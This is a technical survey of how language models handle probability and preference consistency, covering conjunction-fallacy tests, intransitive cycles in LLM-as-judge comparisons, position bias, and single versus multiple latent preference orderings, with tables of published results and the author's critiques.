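| Original | Second | 250 of 250 | 86.5% |
| Edited | First | 0 of 250 | 2.9% |
| Edited | Second | 0 of 250 | 2.2% |

The edit didn't change the logic of the question. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The paper doesn't include the new text, so it is unclear whether the name, the description or something else made the difference. The order of the options can't have been responsible, because reversing it never changed the answer. Jev gave a probability of more than 97% to a logically impossible answer, even though TypeSafe trains the model's probabilities to match actual outcomes.

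The 500 responses to each version repeat one question in two orders, so they are much weaker evidence than responses to 500 separate puzzles would be. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses. It answered correctly every time in eleven scenarios, wrongly every time in nine, and inconsistently in the other ten.

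In 20 scenarios, Jev gave the same answer 500 times in a row, which guessing wouldn't produce, although its error rate of 54% is close to chance. Order mattered in some of the others. Jev chose the conjunction in 60% of responses when it came first and 48% when it came second. In two scenarios, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order changed. The scenarios also differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility of the added event, and the paper doesn't report which of these mattered.

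Jev doesn't fail on every edited puzzle. It answered nine short trick questions correctly in all 500 responses to each, and three of those questions were adapted from known ones.

### Do newer models follow the rule?

Two 2026 studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about newer language models. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, found GPT-5's probability judgments largely coherent. Hasan and colleagues found that most models did no better than guessing on their benchmark on "probably", and they write that this contradicts the GPT-5 finding.

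Two types of problem in the benchmark involve conjunctions. In one, Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at a party, and the question is whether Savir will probably be there. The answer is yes by the entailment rule, because if a conjunction has a probability above one half, each part must too. On questions without negation, the models averaged 85% when asked about the first person and 89% when asked about the second. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 23% and 66%, perhaps because it favoured "no" throughout the benchmark. Bias can also raise scores, as with Qwen3-0.6B, which scored almost 100% here by answering "yes" to nearly everything.

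In the other type, each person will probably be at the party, and the question is whether both probably will. This doesn't follow, because if each has a 0.6 chance of coming and the two decide independently, the chance that both come is 0.36. Average accuracy was 42.8%, the lowest for any type of problem in the benchmark. Hasan and colleagues call the mistake a conjunction fallacy, but it differs from the error people make about Linda, because a model can overestimate the chance that both people come and still consider it lower than the chance that Savir does.

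Some of these answers may not be errors. In one version, Savir will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation, and the question is whether Savir will probably do both. If the presentation is at the event, giving it requires attending, so the answer should be yes, but the scoring counts yes as wrong. On questions without negation, the models gave the expected "no" 39% of the time in this version and 52% in the version with two people. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 4% and 100%.

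Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers instead. They took their questions from an earlier study, in which people estimated the chances of various results shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. One question might be about Biden winning Ohio, and another about Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered 78 of these questions in each of 553 runs, with a prompt that gave it the age, gender, education and home state of one of the human participants.

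| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors in which the conjunction was above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 100 when adding Trump's and Biden's chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in almost one in five judgments. When the researchers asked about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, the rate was 12.9%. GPT-5's knowledge of the 2020 result therefore doesn't explain why it did better than people.

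The design may explain why GPT-5 was nearly perfect on one rule but not on the other. Its prompt included its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, the first number was still in the prompt, so it could subtract that number from 100. By the time GPT-5 reached most of the conjunctions, the numbers for single states had dropped out of the prompt.

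Many of the errors may also have involved near-ties. The reported averages imply that GPT-5 gave Trump about a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 91% chance of winning Missouri. A coherent estimate for winning both would be between 59% and 68%, and it should be near the top of that range if Trump would rarely win Ohio without Missouri. An estimate a few points too high would then exceed the Ohio figure, but only one at least 23 points too high would exceed both figures. This could explain why GPT-5's errors were mostly small and why it almost never rated a conjunction above both parts.

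GPT-5 made the corresponding error with "or" almost exactly as often, rating "A or B" below one of its parts in 18.7% of cases. Runs with more errors of one kind also tended to have more of the other (correlation 0.97). Imannezhad and colleagues compare this pattern to a theory based on quantum probability, in which judging one event changes how a person judges the next. Ordinary logic could also produce it, because "A or B" is false exactly when not-A and not-B are both true. If GPT-5's ratings for each claim and its negation add up to 100, then rating "A or B" below A is the same as rating "not-A and not-B" above not-A, so every error with "or" would correspond to an error with "and" about the opposite results.

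The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect their conclusions.

| | Hasan and colleagues | Imannezhad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 models, not including GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Task | Draw a conclusion from given premises | Estimate the chances of election results |
| Answer | Yes or no | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Reasoning | Off or at its lowest setting where possible | Medium |
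| Standard | The lower of two accuracies, on questions where yes is right and where no is right | Comparison with people |

A model that favours "no" will fail the benchmark even if it would rank every claim correctly when asked for numbers. GPT-5 looks coherent compared with people who broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of judgments, but a fully coherent forecaster would never break it. The results are therefore compatible. A test of the disagreement should ask the same model both kinds of question with the same amount of reasoning. It should also include direct choices between a conjunction and one of its parts, which neither study used.

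### Memory, resemblance or a different reading?

Memorisation can explain why models do well on the original Linda problem and worse on new versions. It also explains o1's mistake and why using the name "Linda" in a worked example helps. But remembering the answer to one puzzle wouldn't make a model choose the conjunction in another, so the wrong answers need a different explanation.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to resemblance, which they called representativeness. People judge how well each statement matches the description, and "feminist bank teller" matches Linda better than "bank teller" does. The results with Kai fit this explanation, because models did better when the added detail no longer matched the description. In the café experiment, ChatGPT also cited matching details to explain its choices, but a model can write such an explanation whatever the actual reason for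 its choice.

*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes a related idea, that people average the chances of the parts. If Linda has an 80% chance of being a feminist and a 10% chance of being a bank teller, the average is 45%, which puts the conjunction between the two, as in the popular ranking. GPT-5 can't have done this regularly, because an average of two different numbers is always above the smaller one. It would have broken the rule in nearly every conjunction instead of 18.8% of them.

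The wording may also contribute to the effect. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists misinterpretation of the language as one of three main types of explanation. Someone who sees the two options together may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, choosing the conjunction is correct if most bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists.

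This reading fits the results with Kai as well as resemblance does. Few law enforcement workers learn the ukulele, so someone who read the options this way would also choose the single claim when the detail changed. But it explains the election errors poorly. Questions about single states came before any conjunctions, so there was no reason to read "Trump wins Ohio" as "Trump wins Ohio but loses Missouri".

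New puzzles could separate these explanations. Suppose Mary, the vegetarian student with three dogs, has a 5% chance of being a waitress. An experimenter could ask a model whether it is more likely that she is a waitress, or that she is a waitress and one of the details in the table is also true. In the table, "single" means that the model would choose "waitress" alone.

| Added detail | Resemblance | Averaging | Reading "A" as "A and not B" | Correct answer |
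|---|---|---|---|---|
| She volunteers at an animal shelter (fits the description, 20% likely) | Conjunction | Conjunction | Single | Single |
| She was born on a weekday (doesn't affect the fit, about 71% likely) | Single | Conjunction | Conjunction | Single |
| She was born at a weekend (doesn't affect the fit, about 29% likely) | Single | Conjunction | Single | Single |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the three questions. The experiment would need many characters like Mary and would need to present every pair in both orders, since Jev's answers sometimes depended on order alone. It could also check whether the model was misreading the single claim by changing it to "Mary is a waitress, whether or not she volunteers at an animal shelter." If so, the model should then stop choosing the conjunction.

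To test whether a model is relying on memory, the experimenter could start from the original Linda problem and change the name, then the description, then the occupation, while keeping the added detail roughly as likely and as fitting as in the original. If accuracy dropped when only the name changed, the model must have relied on recognising "Linda". The experimenter could also usefully include the altered question that misled o1, because a model that merely repeats the familiar answer will get the original right and the altered version wrong.

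## How often do pairwise judgments form cycles?

No ranking of claims can fit a cycle of pairwise judgments, whereas a model can commit the conjunction fallacy and still rank claims consistently. It is unknown how often language models produce cycles when they judge likelihood, because no published study appears to have asked a model to compare three or more claims pair by pair and counted the cycles. Most measurements come from studies in which LLM judges compare the quality of texts. Cycles without ties usually make up less than 5% of triples in these studies, compared with 25% for random guesses, though two judges released in 2025 exceeded 10%.

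### Evidence on likelihood

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) proposes the method closest to a direct test of transitivity. A model is shown two questions with its own answers and picks the one it is more confident it answered correctly. The answers stay fixed, so transitivity should hold. But the method is meant to give each question a confidence score, on the theory that models can compare two questions more easily than they can choose between confidence levels of 85% and 90%. Scores always form an ordering, so converting the comparisons into scores removes any cycles without measuring them.

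Other studies ask models for probabilities directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven recent models against the law of total probability, which requires a claim's probability to equal a weighted average of its probability if a second claim is true and its probability if the second claim is false. Across 90 items, Claude Haiku had the largest average violation and GPT the smallest. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar violations by GPT-4. These results aren't evidence about cycles, because single numbers can't form a cycle even when they break other rules.

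Cycles could arise if a model in effect made a new estimate for each comparison. GPT-4's repeated estimates of the same event varied most when the event had a middling probability, so a model that did this would probably produce more cycles among such events than among near-certain or near-impossible ones.

The next best evidence comes from factual comparisons of quantities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open models on tasks that included comparing 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set. For every model and task, the choice probabilities departed further from strong stochastic transitivity than a single noisy ordering could explain. But the study measured the average size of these departures, and a departure can occur without a cycle.

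LLM judges have attracted more attention because developers use them to rank chatbots, and a cycle makes such a ranking partly arbitrary. A direct test of likelihood judgments would take only 132 prompts for twelve uncertain events. The events form 66 pairs, each asked about in both orders, and 220 triples that can be checked for cycles.

### Cycles and ties in AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues did the most detailed study of cycles in judges' verdicts. They compared 20 chatbots using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with responses from many chatbots. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo (the November 2023 version) and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge saw each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four token-probability readings.

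They looked closely at four groups of three chatbots, chosen by how far apart their AlpacaEval scores were. The table shows the share of instructions on which each judge's preferences were intransitive, first with near-even results counted as ties and then without ties.

| Chatbots, from best to worst | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
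|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (two large gaps) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (large gap, small gap) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (small gap, large gap) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, an early GPT-4 (two small gaps) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The paper's headline figures are the ones with ties: about 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second range looks close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the two numbers measure different things. Xu and colleagues treated any probability from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, so each pair had three possible results and each triple had 27. Of these, 13 fit an ordering with ties and 14 don't. Only two of the 14 are cycles with a winner in every pair. The rest involve ties, as when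 A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. A judge that picked "win", "loss" or "tie" at random would break the rule 52% of the time. (The paper's printed list of the 14 patterns includes the ordinary ranking B, A, C. This must be a misprint, since that ranking alone would occur far more often than the lowest rates in the table, which represent two instructions out of 805.)

Counting ties this way can also penalise a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B, and B over C, with probability 0.52 each. It will then pick A over C with probability 0.54. The first two results count as ties and the third as a win, so the triple is counted as a violation, even though a single set of scores fits all three probabilities exactly.

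The columns without ties are therefore the right ones to compare with 25%, and both judges are far below it. The large difference between the judges also disappears in these columns. This is surprising, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs. Averaging the two orders cancelled most of this position bias and left probabilities very close to one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then decided the winner. A preference for length is transitive, so a judge can avoid cycles without recognising quality.

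### The graded measure

Xu and colleagues' graded measure, which compares each choice probability with a prediction from the other two pairs, avoids the sharp boundary between a tie and a win. If *s* is the log-odds of a choice, ln(P / (1 − P)), the prediction for A and C is

predicted P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*<sub>AB</sub> + *s*<sub>BC</sub>)).

For example, rates of 0.7 for A over B and 0.6 for B over C predict a rate of about 0.78 for A over C. An observed rate of 0.78 adds nothing to the score, 0.55 adds some, and 0.1 adds a lot. The distance between prediction and observation is calculated with a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

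GPT-4-Turbo's average score rose from 0.112 for the chatbots with two large gaps to 0.143 for those with two small gaps. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 in all four groups, even though it produced few cycles without ties. The formula probably explains this contrast. As printed, it measures the distances before averaging over the two orders, so strong position bias can raise the score even if the bias cancels out in the average. A high graded score may therefore reflect position bias more than cyclic judgments.

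### Close texts and position bias

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity more often when the chatbots it compared were closer in quality. The four groups show this trend only roughly, but Xu and colleagues also found it across all possible triples of the 20 chatbots. Both the share of violations and the graded score were highest where the gaps in quality were near zero.

The researchers then asked whether position bias could explain all the violations. In the group with two small gaps, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference on all three pairs after swapping for 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences broke transitivity on only one of those 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge may also apply criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors. One case is enough to show that violations can occur without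 a flip, but it is weak evidence that a second cause matters much.

These figures also don't prove that position bias caused the other 67. When two responses are almost equally good, the judge is more likely to reverse its choice after a swap and more likely to produce a cycle, so near-ties could cause both. A better test would compare triples with equally small quality gaps but different amounts of position bias.

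### Cycles disappear when instructions are pooled

Developers usually want to know which chatbot is better overall, so Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences across all the instructions. None of the 1,140 possible triples of the twenty chatbots formed a cycle. When the researchers used a single reading for each comparison, in one random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

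Smaller inconsistencies remained after pooling. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's (0.50), and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's at a rate of 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 0.72.

Such differences matter because AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their win rates against one fixed baseline. If the pooled rates satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, every baseline would produce the same ranking, except where chatbots tied. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. The pooled judgments therefore satisfied weak but not strong stochastic transitivity, although some of the changes in rank may reflect tiny differences between similar chatbots.

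The results for single instructions are more relevant here than the pooled results, because pooling has no obvious equivalent for a single judgment of likelihood. A judge can compare two chatbots on 805 instructions, but there is only one question about whether a parcel is more likely to arrive on Monday or Tuesday. An experimenter can average over orders, wordings and repeated samples, but this removes noise without adding evidence about the parcel.

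### Written reasoning

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but more intransitive. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for the three chatbots with two small gaps. The checklists consisted of yes/no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each instruction.

| Prompt | Instructions with no flips | Violations, with ties | Violations, no ties |
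|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, judge may declare a tie | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist and ties | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also found more intransitivity with reasoning, but the effect was much smaller. They tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench replies, and combined the judgments from the two orders in two ways. One method took a verdict from each order and called the pair a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The other averaged the probabilities and then picked the winner.

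| Judge | How the two orders were combined | Intransitive with reasoning | Intransitive without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate verdicts | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | Averaged probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate verdicts | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Averaged probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% |

The method of combining the orders mattered far more than reasoning. Without reasoning, averaging the probabilities cut Llama's rate from 21.8% to 2.3%. As with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a judge can look highly intransitive if disagreements count as ties, but fairly transitive otherwise.

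The study also suggests why reasoning increases intransitivity. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, so A wins. After writing an argument, the judge will probably give its conclusion a probability near 1, so A's two probabilities might become 1 and 0. The average is then 0.5, so the mild preference for A is lost, and the result is either a tie or a win by a tiny margin. On MT-Bench, reasoning reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities from 0.114 to 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1.

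This also helps reconcile Xu and colleagues' finding of fewer flips with reasoning and Wang and colleagues' finding of more cases of severe position bias. Reasoning seems to make changes of preference less frequent but larger. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, it reduced the average difference between the two orders from 0.132 to 0.108 but raised the average squared difference, which gives more weight to large changes, from 0.056 to 0.100.

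A judge may also use different criteria for different pairs when it writes out its reasoning, which is how Liu and colleagues explained their results on summaries. If this were the main cause in GPT-4-Turbo, we might expect more violations even on instructions where swapping changed nothing. But reasoning produced only one violation among the 301 such instructions. The number rose to five or ten when the prompt also included a checklist or allowed ties, so shifting criteria may play a small part.

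Verdicts did not get worse when cycles became more common. With averaged probabilities, reasoning raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3% for GPT-4o and from 76.5% to 80.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Newer measurements

Two papers from 2026 count only cycles in which every pair has a winner, which makes their results easier to compare with chance. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions.

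| Judge | Study | Texts compared | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gupta and Kumar | Summaries, for coherence | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gupta and Kumar | Summaries, for coherence | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Gupta and Kumar | Summaries, for coherence | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Gupta and Kumar | Summaries, for coherence | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | 12.2% |
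| Gemini 2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | 15.3% |

Although the papers are recent, the judges they tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so none of these figures describes the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger judges have often produced fewer cycles, but the results for long answers don't show steady improvement over time, since Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 are both newer than GPT-4o.

The rates for long answers may also use a different denominator. *LFQA-HP-1M* classes some triples as untestable. For example, if B beats both A and C, the comparison between A and C can't complete a cycle. Excluding such triples leaves the number of cycles unchanged but raises the percentage, and it also raises the rate expected from guessing above 25%.

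Gupta and Kumar warn that a low average can hide problems with particular documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle when the judges compared coherence, and two-thirds did when Llama compared fluency. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for Llama on coherence. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. At its average rate, about 90% of documents would have had a cycle if the cycles fell at random, but only 50% did, and on the worst document 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic.

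The judges saw each pair three times, so they can't have seen the two orders equally often. Position bias could therefore have created some of these cycles and hidden others.

A low cycle rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the example of a procedure that shuffles the items at random and answers every question according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but it gives a different ranking each time. They therefore measured cycles within a run and agreement between runs separately. When models compared people's priority for housing support and emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run.

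Pokharel and colleagues also found that, as the number of items grew, cycles became rarer in simulations based on the Bradley–Terry model, but the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant with real cases.

### Why there are more errors than cycles

A judge can make many mistakes without producing many cycles. Suppose the correct ordering is A, B, C. If the judge gets only A and B the wrong way round, its answers form the ordering B, A, C, which has no cycle. A cycle appears only if the judge is wrong about A and C alone, or right about A and C alone. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle is

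ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε).

An error rate of 13% would therefore make about 11% of triples cyclic, and an error rate of 50% would give the 25% expected by chance. Errors tend to occur on close pairs, which are often neighbours in the ordering, so cycles should be rarer than the formula predicts.

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the error rate ε without knowing the right answers. A model compares every pair of texts in both orders. Each text's score is its wins minus its losses, and a pair counts as a tie if the two answers disagree. For 100 texts in a perfect ranking, the scores would be 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Errors pull the scores towards zero, and the method uses simulations to find the error rate that would shrink them by the observed amount.

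Li tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on five sets of 100 texts. Most estimates were below 20% for advertising slogans, short poems and academic abstracts, with exceptions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimates for meaningless paragraphs were between 20% and 50%. A high figure is reassuring for meaningless paragraphs, since none of them is better than the others.

The estimates depended heavily on the prompt. Three variants, including one in Chinese, changed them on average by 35% to 39% of their original size. The Chinese prompt more than doubled the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B.

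The method's central assumption, that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, also fails a simple check. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the estimated error rate was 13%, so the two orders should disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs. They disagreed on 39%. Allowing a different error rate for each position, as Li also does, barely changes the prediction. Errors concentrated on close pairs would explain the gap, because they cause many disagreements but have little effect on the overall spread of scores. The 13% is therefore a better measure of how far the judgments depart from a clean ranking than of the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Even an estimated error rate of zero would not show that the ranking was correct, since a judge that always chose the longer text would also score zero.

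### Are cycles between texts mistakes?

A cycle among texts may be reasonable if quality has several dimensions. For example, a judge might compare three essays two at a time on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and choose the essay that is better on at least two of these criteria. The judge could then prefer essay A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Essay | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
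| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Z | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The judge will choose Y over X, X over Z and Z over Y, which forms a cycle even though every choice follows the same sensible rule. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that majority voting over three dimensions can produce cycles of any length and strength. It can also reproduce any set of choice probabilities for three items, so no single triple could count against this explanation. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, points out that a judge can also produce cycles by giving most weight to different aspects in different comparisons.

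The judge studies give little sign that trade-offs between criteria are the main source of cycles. If they were, asking about one criterion at a time should remove most cycles. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared summaries this way, and cycles were most widespread for fluency, on which the summaries hardly differed. Preferences based on reasonable trade-offs should also stay the same when the two options swap positions, so cycles should remain among these stable preferences. But GPT-4-Turbo's violations almost vanished on instructions where its preferences were stable. Random variation and position bias on close pairs fit both results better. The first result doesn't rule out trade-offs, though, because a single criterion such as fluency can have several aspects.

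This defence doesn't apply to judgments of likelihood, because judging which of two claims is more likely requires combining all the evidence. A model might still produce a cycle by relying on different clues in different pairs, such as a weather forecast in one and the courier's usual schedule in another. Unlike the judge of the three essays, it would be making a mistake, because it would have failed to combine the evidence. The comparisons of cities and isotopes show that a model's choices can be inconsistent even when only one ordering is correct. Near-ties and position bias could produce cycles in likelihood judgments just as they do in judgments of quality, so an experimenter would need to check that a cycle persists across both orders and repeated samples before treating it as more than noise.

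## Is there one ordering behind the answers, several, or none?

A low rate of cycles fits several explanations of a model's answers. Suppose a model picks Monday over Tuesday as the likelier delivery day in 80% of runs. It could have a single ordering that puts Monday above Tuesday and make an error in one run out of five. It could switch between several orderings and, in 80% of runs, use one that puts Monday above Tuesday. Or it could have no ordering and answer each question from whatever clues that pair of claims brings up.

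These hypotheses overlap. If each run adds fresh noise to every item's score, the noisy scores still put the items in some order. One ordering with noisy scores is then also a mixture of orderings, with most runs producing similar orders. But errors in the answers themselves can produce rates that no mixture of orderings allows, such as 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. The table assumes that noise in the scores is bell-shaped and independent, and that errors in the answers occur at most half the time on any pair.

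| Hypothesis | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, all scores equally noisy | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| One ordering, some scores noisier than others | Must hold | Can fail | Must hold |
| One ordering, errors in the answers | Must hold | Can fail | Can fail |
| Several orderings | Can fail | Can fail | Must hold |
| No ordering | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

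No published study appears to have compared these hypotheses using judgments of likelihood. The evidence comes from preferences, moral choices and factual comparisons of quantities.

### One noisy ordering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the main case for a single ordering in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each model most questions ten times with the two outcomes in each order, and combined the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

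The researchers then gave each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, which describes how much the score varies from one choice to the next. Their model predicts that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large gap into a probability near 1.

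More capable models fitted this description better. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random guessing. The fitted scores also predicted new choices more accurately as models grew. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the scores correlated strongly across seven languages, several rewordings, different option labels and prompts full of unrelated programming text.

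Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on a model's internal activity as the model processed one outcome at a time. In larger models, this predictor was nearly as accurate as the fitted scores. Because it scores each outcome separately, its predicted choices always form an ordering. Its success suggests that most choices depend on something the model represents about each outcome, regardless of the alternative.

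This is good evidence for a broad ordering of preferences, but weaker evidence about close calls. Many of the outcomes differ so much in value that a model can rank them without fine judgment, and a random trio will usually include an easy comparison. A correlation across a long list can also stay high when neighbouring items swap places.

The researchers interpret the remaining order effects as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns answers like the $3,000 one into a tie, and for many models this helped the fitted scores predict new choices.

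That improvement would occur whenever averaging cancels out position bias, so it doesn't show that the models were expressing indifference. The example with the car also uses large steps. If $3,000 and the car were exactly tied, a few extra dollars should settle the choice. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, it would be treating the car as equal to two different sums, one of them plainly better, which no ordering allows, even with ties. The order effect would then mark a range in which the model has no firm preference, rather than a tie.

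### Several orderings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues against starting with the assumption of a single ordering. The study asked seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare cities by population and isotopes by half-life, choose the funnier of two jokes, and decide which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items. The researchers varied the wording and order of the questions and labelled the items with randomly chosen letters.

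They first tested whether one noisy ordering could account for the answers. They ranked the items by average win rate and, for every trio A, B, C in that order, measured how far P(A over C) fell below the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). Under strong stochastic transitivity the true shortfall is always zero, but with limited samples some will appear by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger gap never lowered the probability.

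The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task, even with wording and order fixed, so neither prompt changes nor position bias can fully explain it. In one example of a cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

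The excess over the simulated level varied greatly. With wording and order fixed, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on half-lives was typically 7.7 percentage points above that level, while Qwen 3.6 35B's shortfall on city populations was 0.02 points above it. An excess as small as Qwen's has no practical importance and could come from the method, because the fitted curve relies on an approximation that works best when scores are close together.

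The test also rules out less than the study suggests, because it assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets some scores vary more than others, so it can violate strong transitivity even with a single ordering. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and A's score has a spread of 3 while the others have a spread of 0.5. The model then gives probabilities of 0.63 for A over B, 0.92 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C, but strong transitivity requires at least 0.92 for A over C. The test therefore counts against a single ordering with equal noise, but it does not rule out a single ordering in which the language model is much less sure about some items than others.

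### The mixture model

The study's alternative combines several Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the language model in effect draws one component, *k*, with probability π<sub>k</sub>. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise chooses according to that component's scores. Adding up the possibilities gives

P(A over B) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> [α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) / (1 + e^−(*a*<sub>k</sub> − *b*<sub>k</sub>))],

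where *a*<sub>k</sub> and *b*<sub>k</sub> are the scores of A and B in component *k*. The coin toss allows for models that say they are picking at random, as some do in difficult moral cases.

The researchers allowed up to five components and reported an effective number that accounts for their weights. Two equally weighted components count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. Asterisks in the table mark fits where the estimation procedure didn't converge properly.

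| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 2.81* |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 2.85 |

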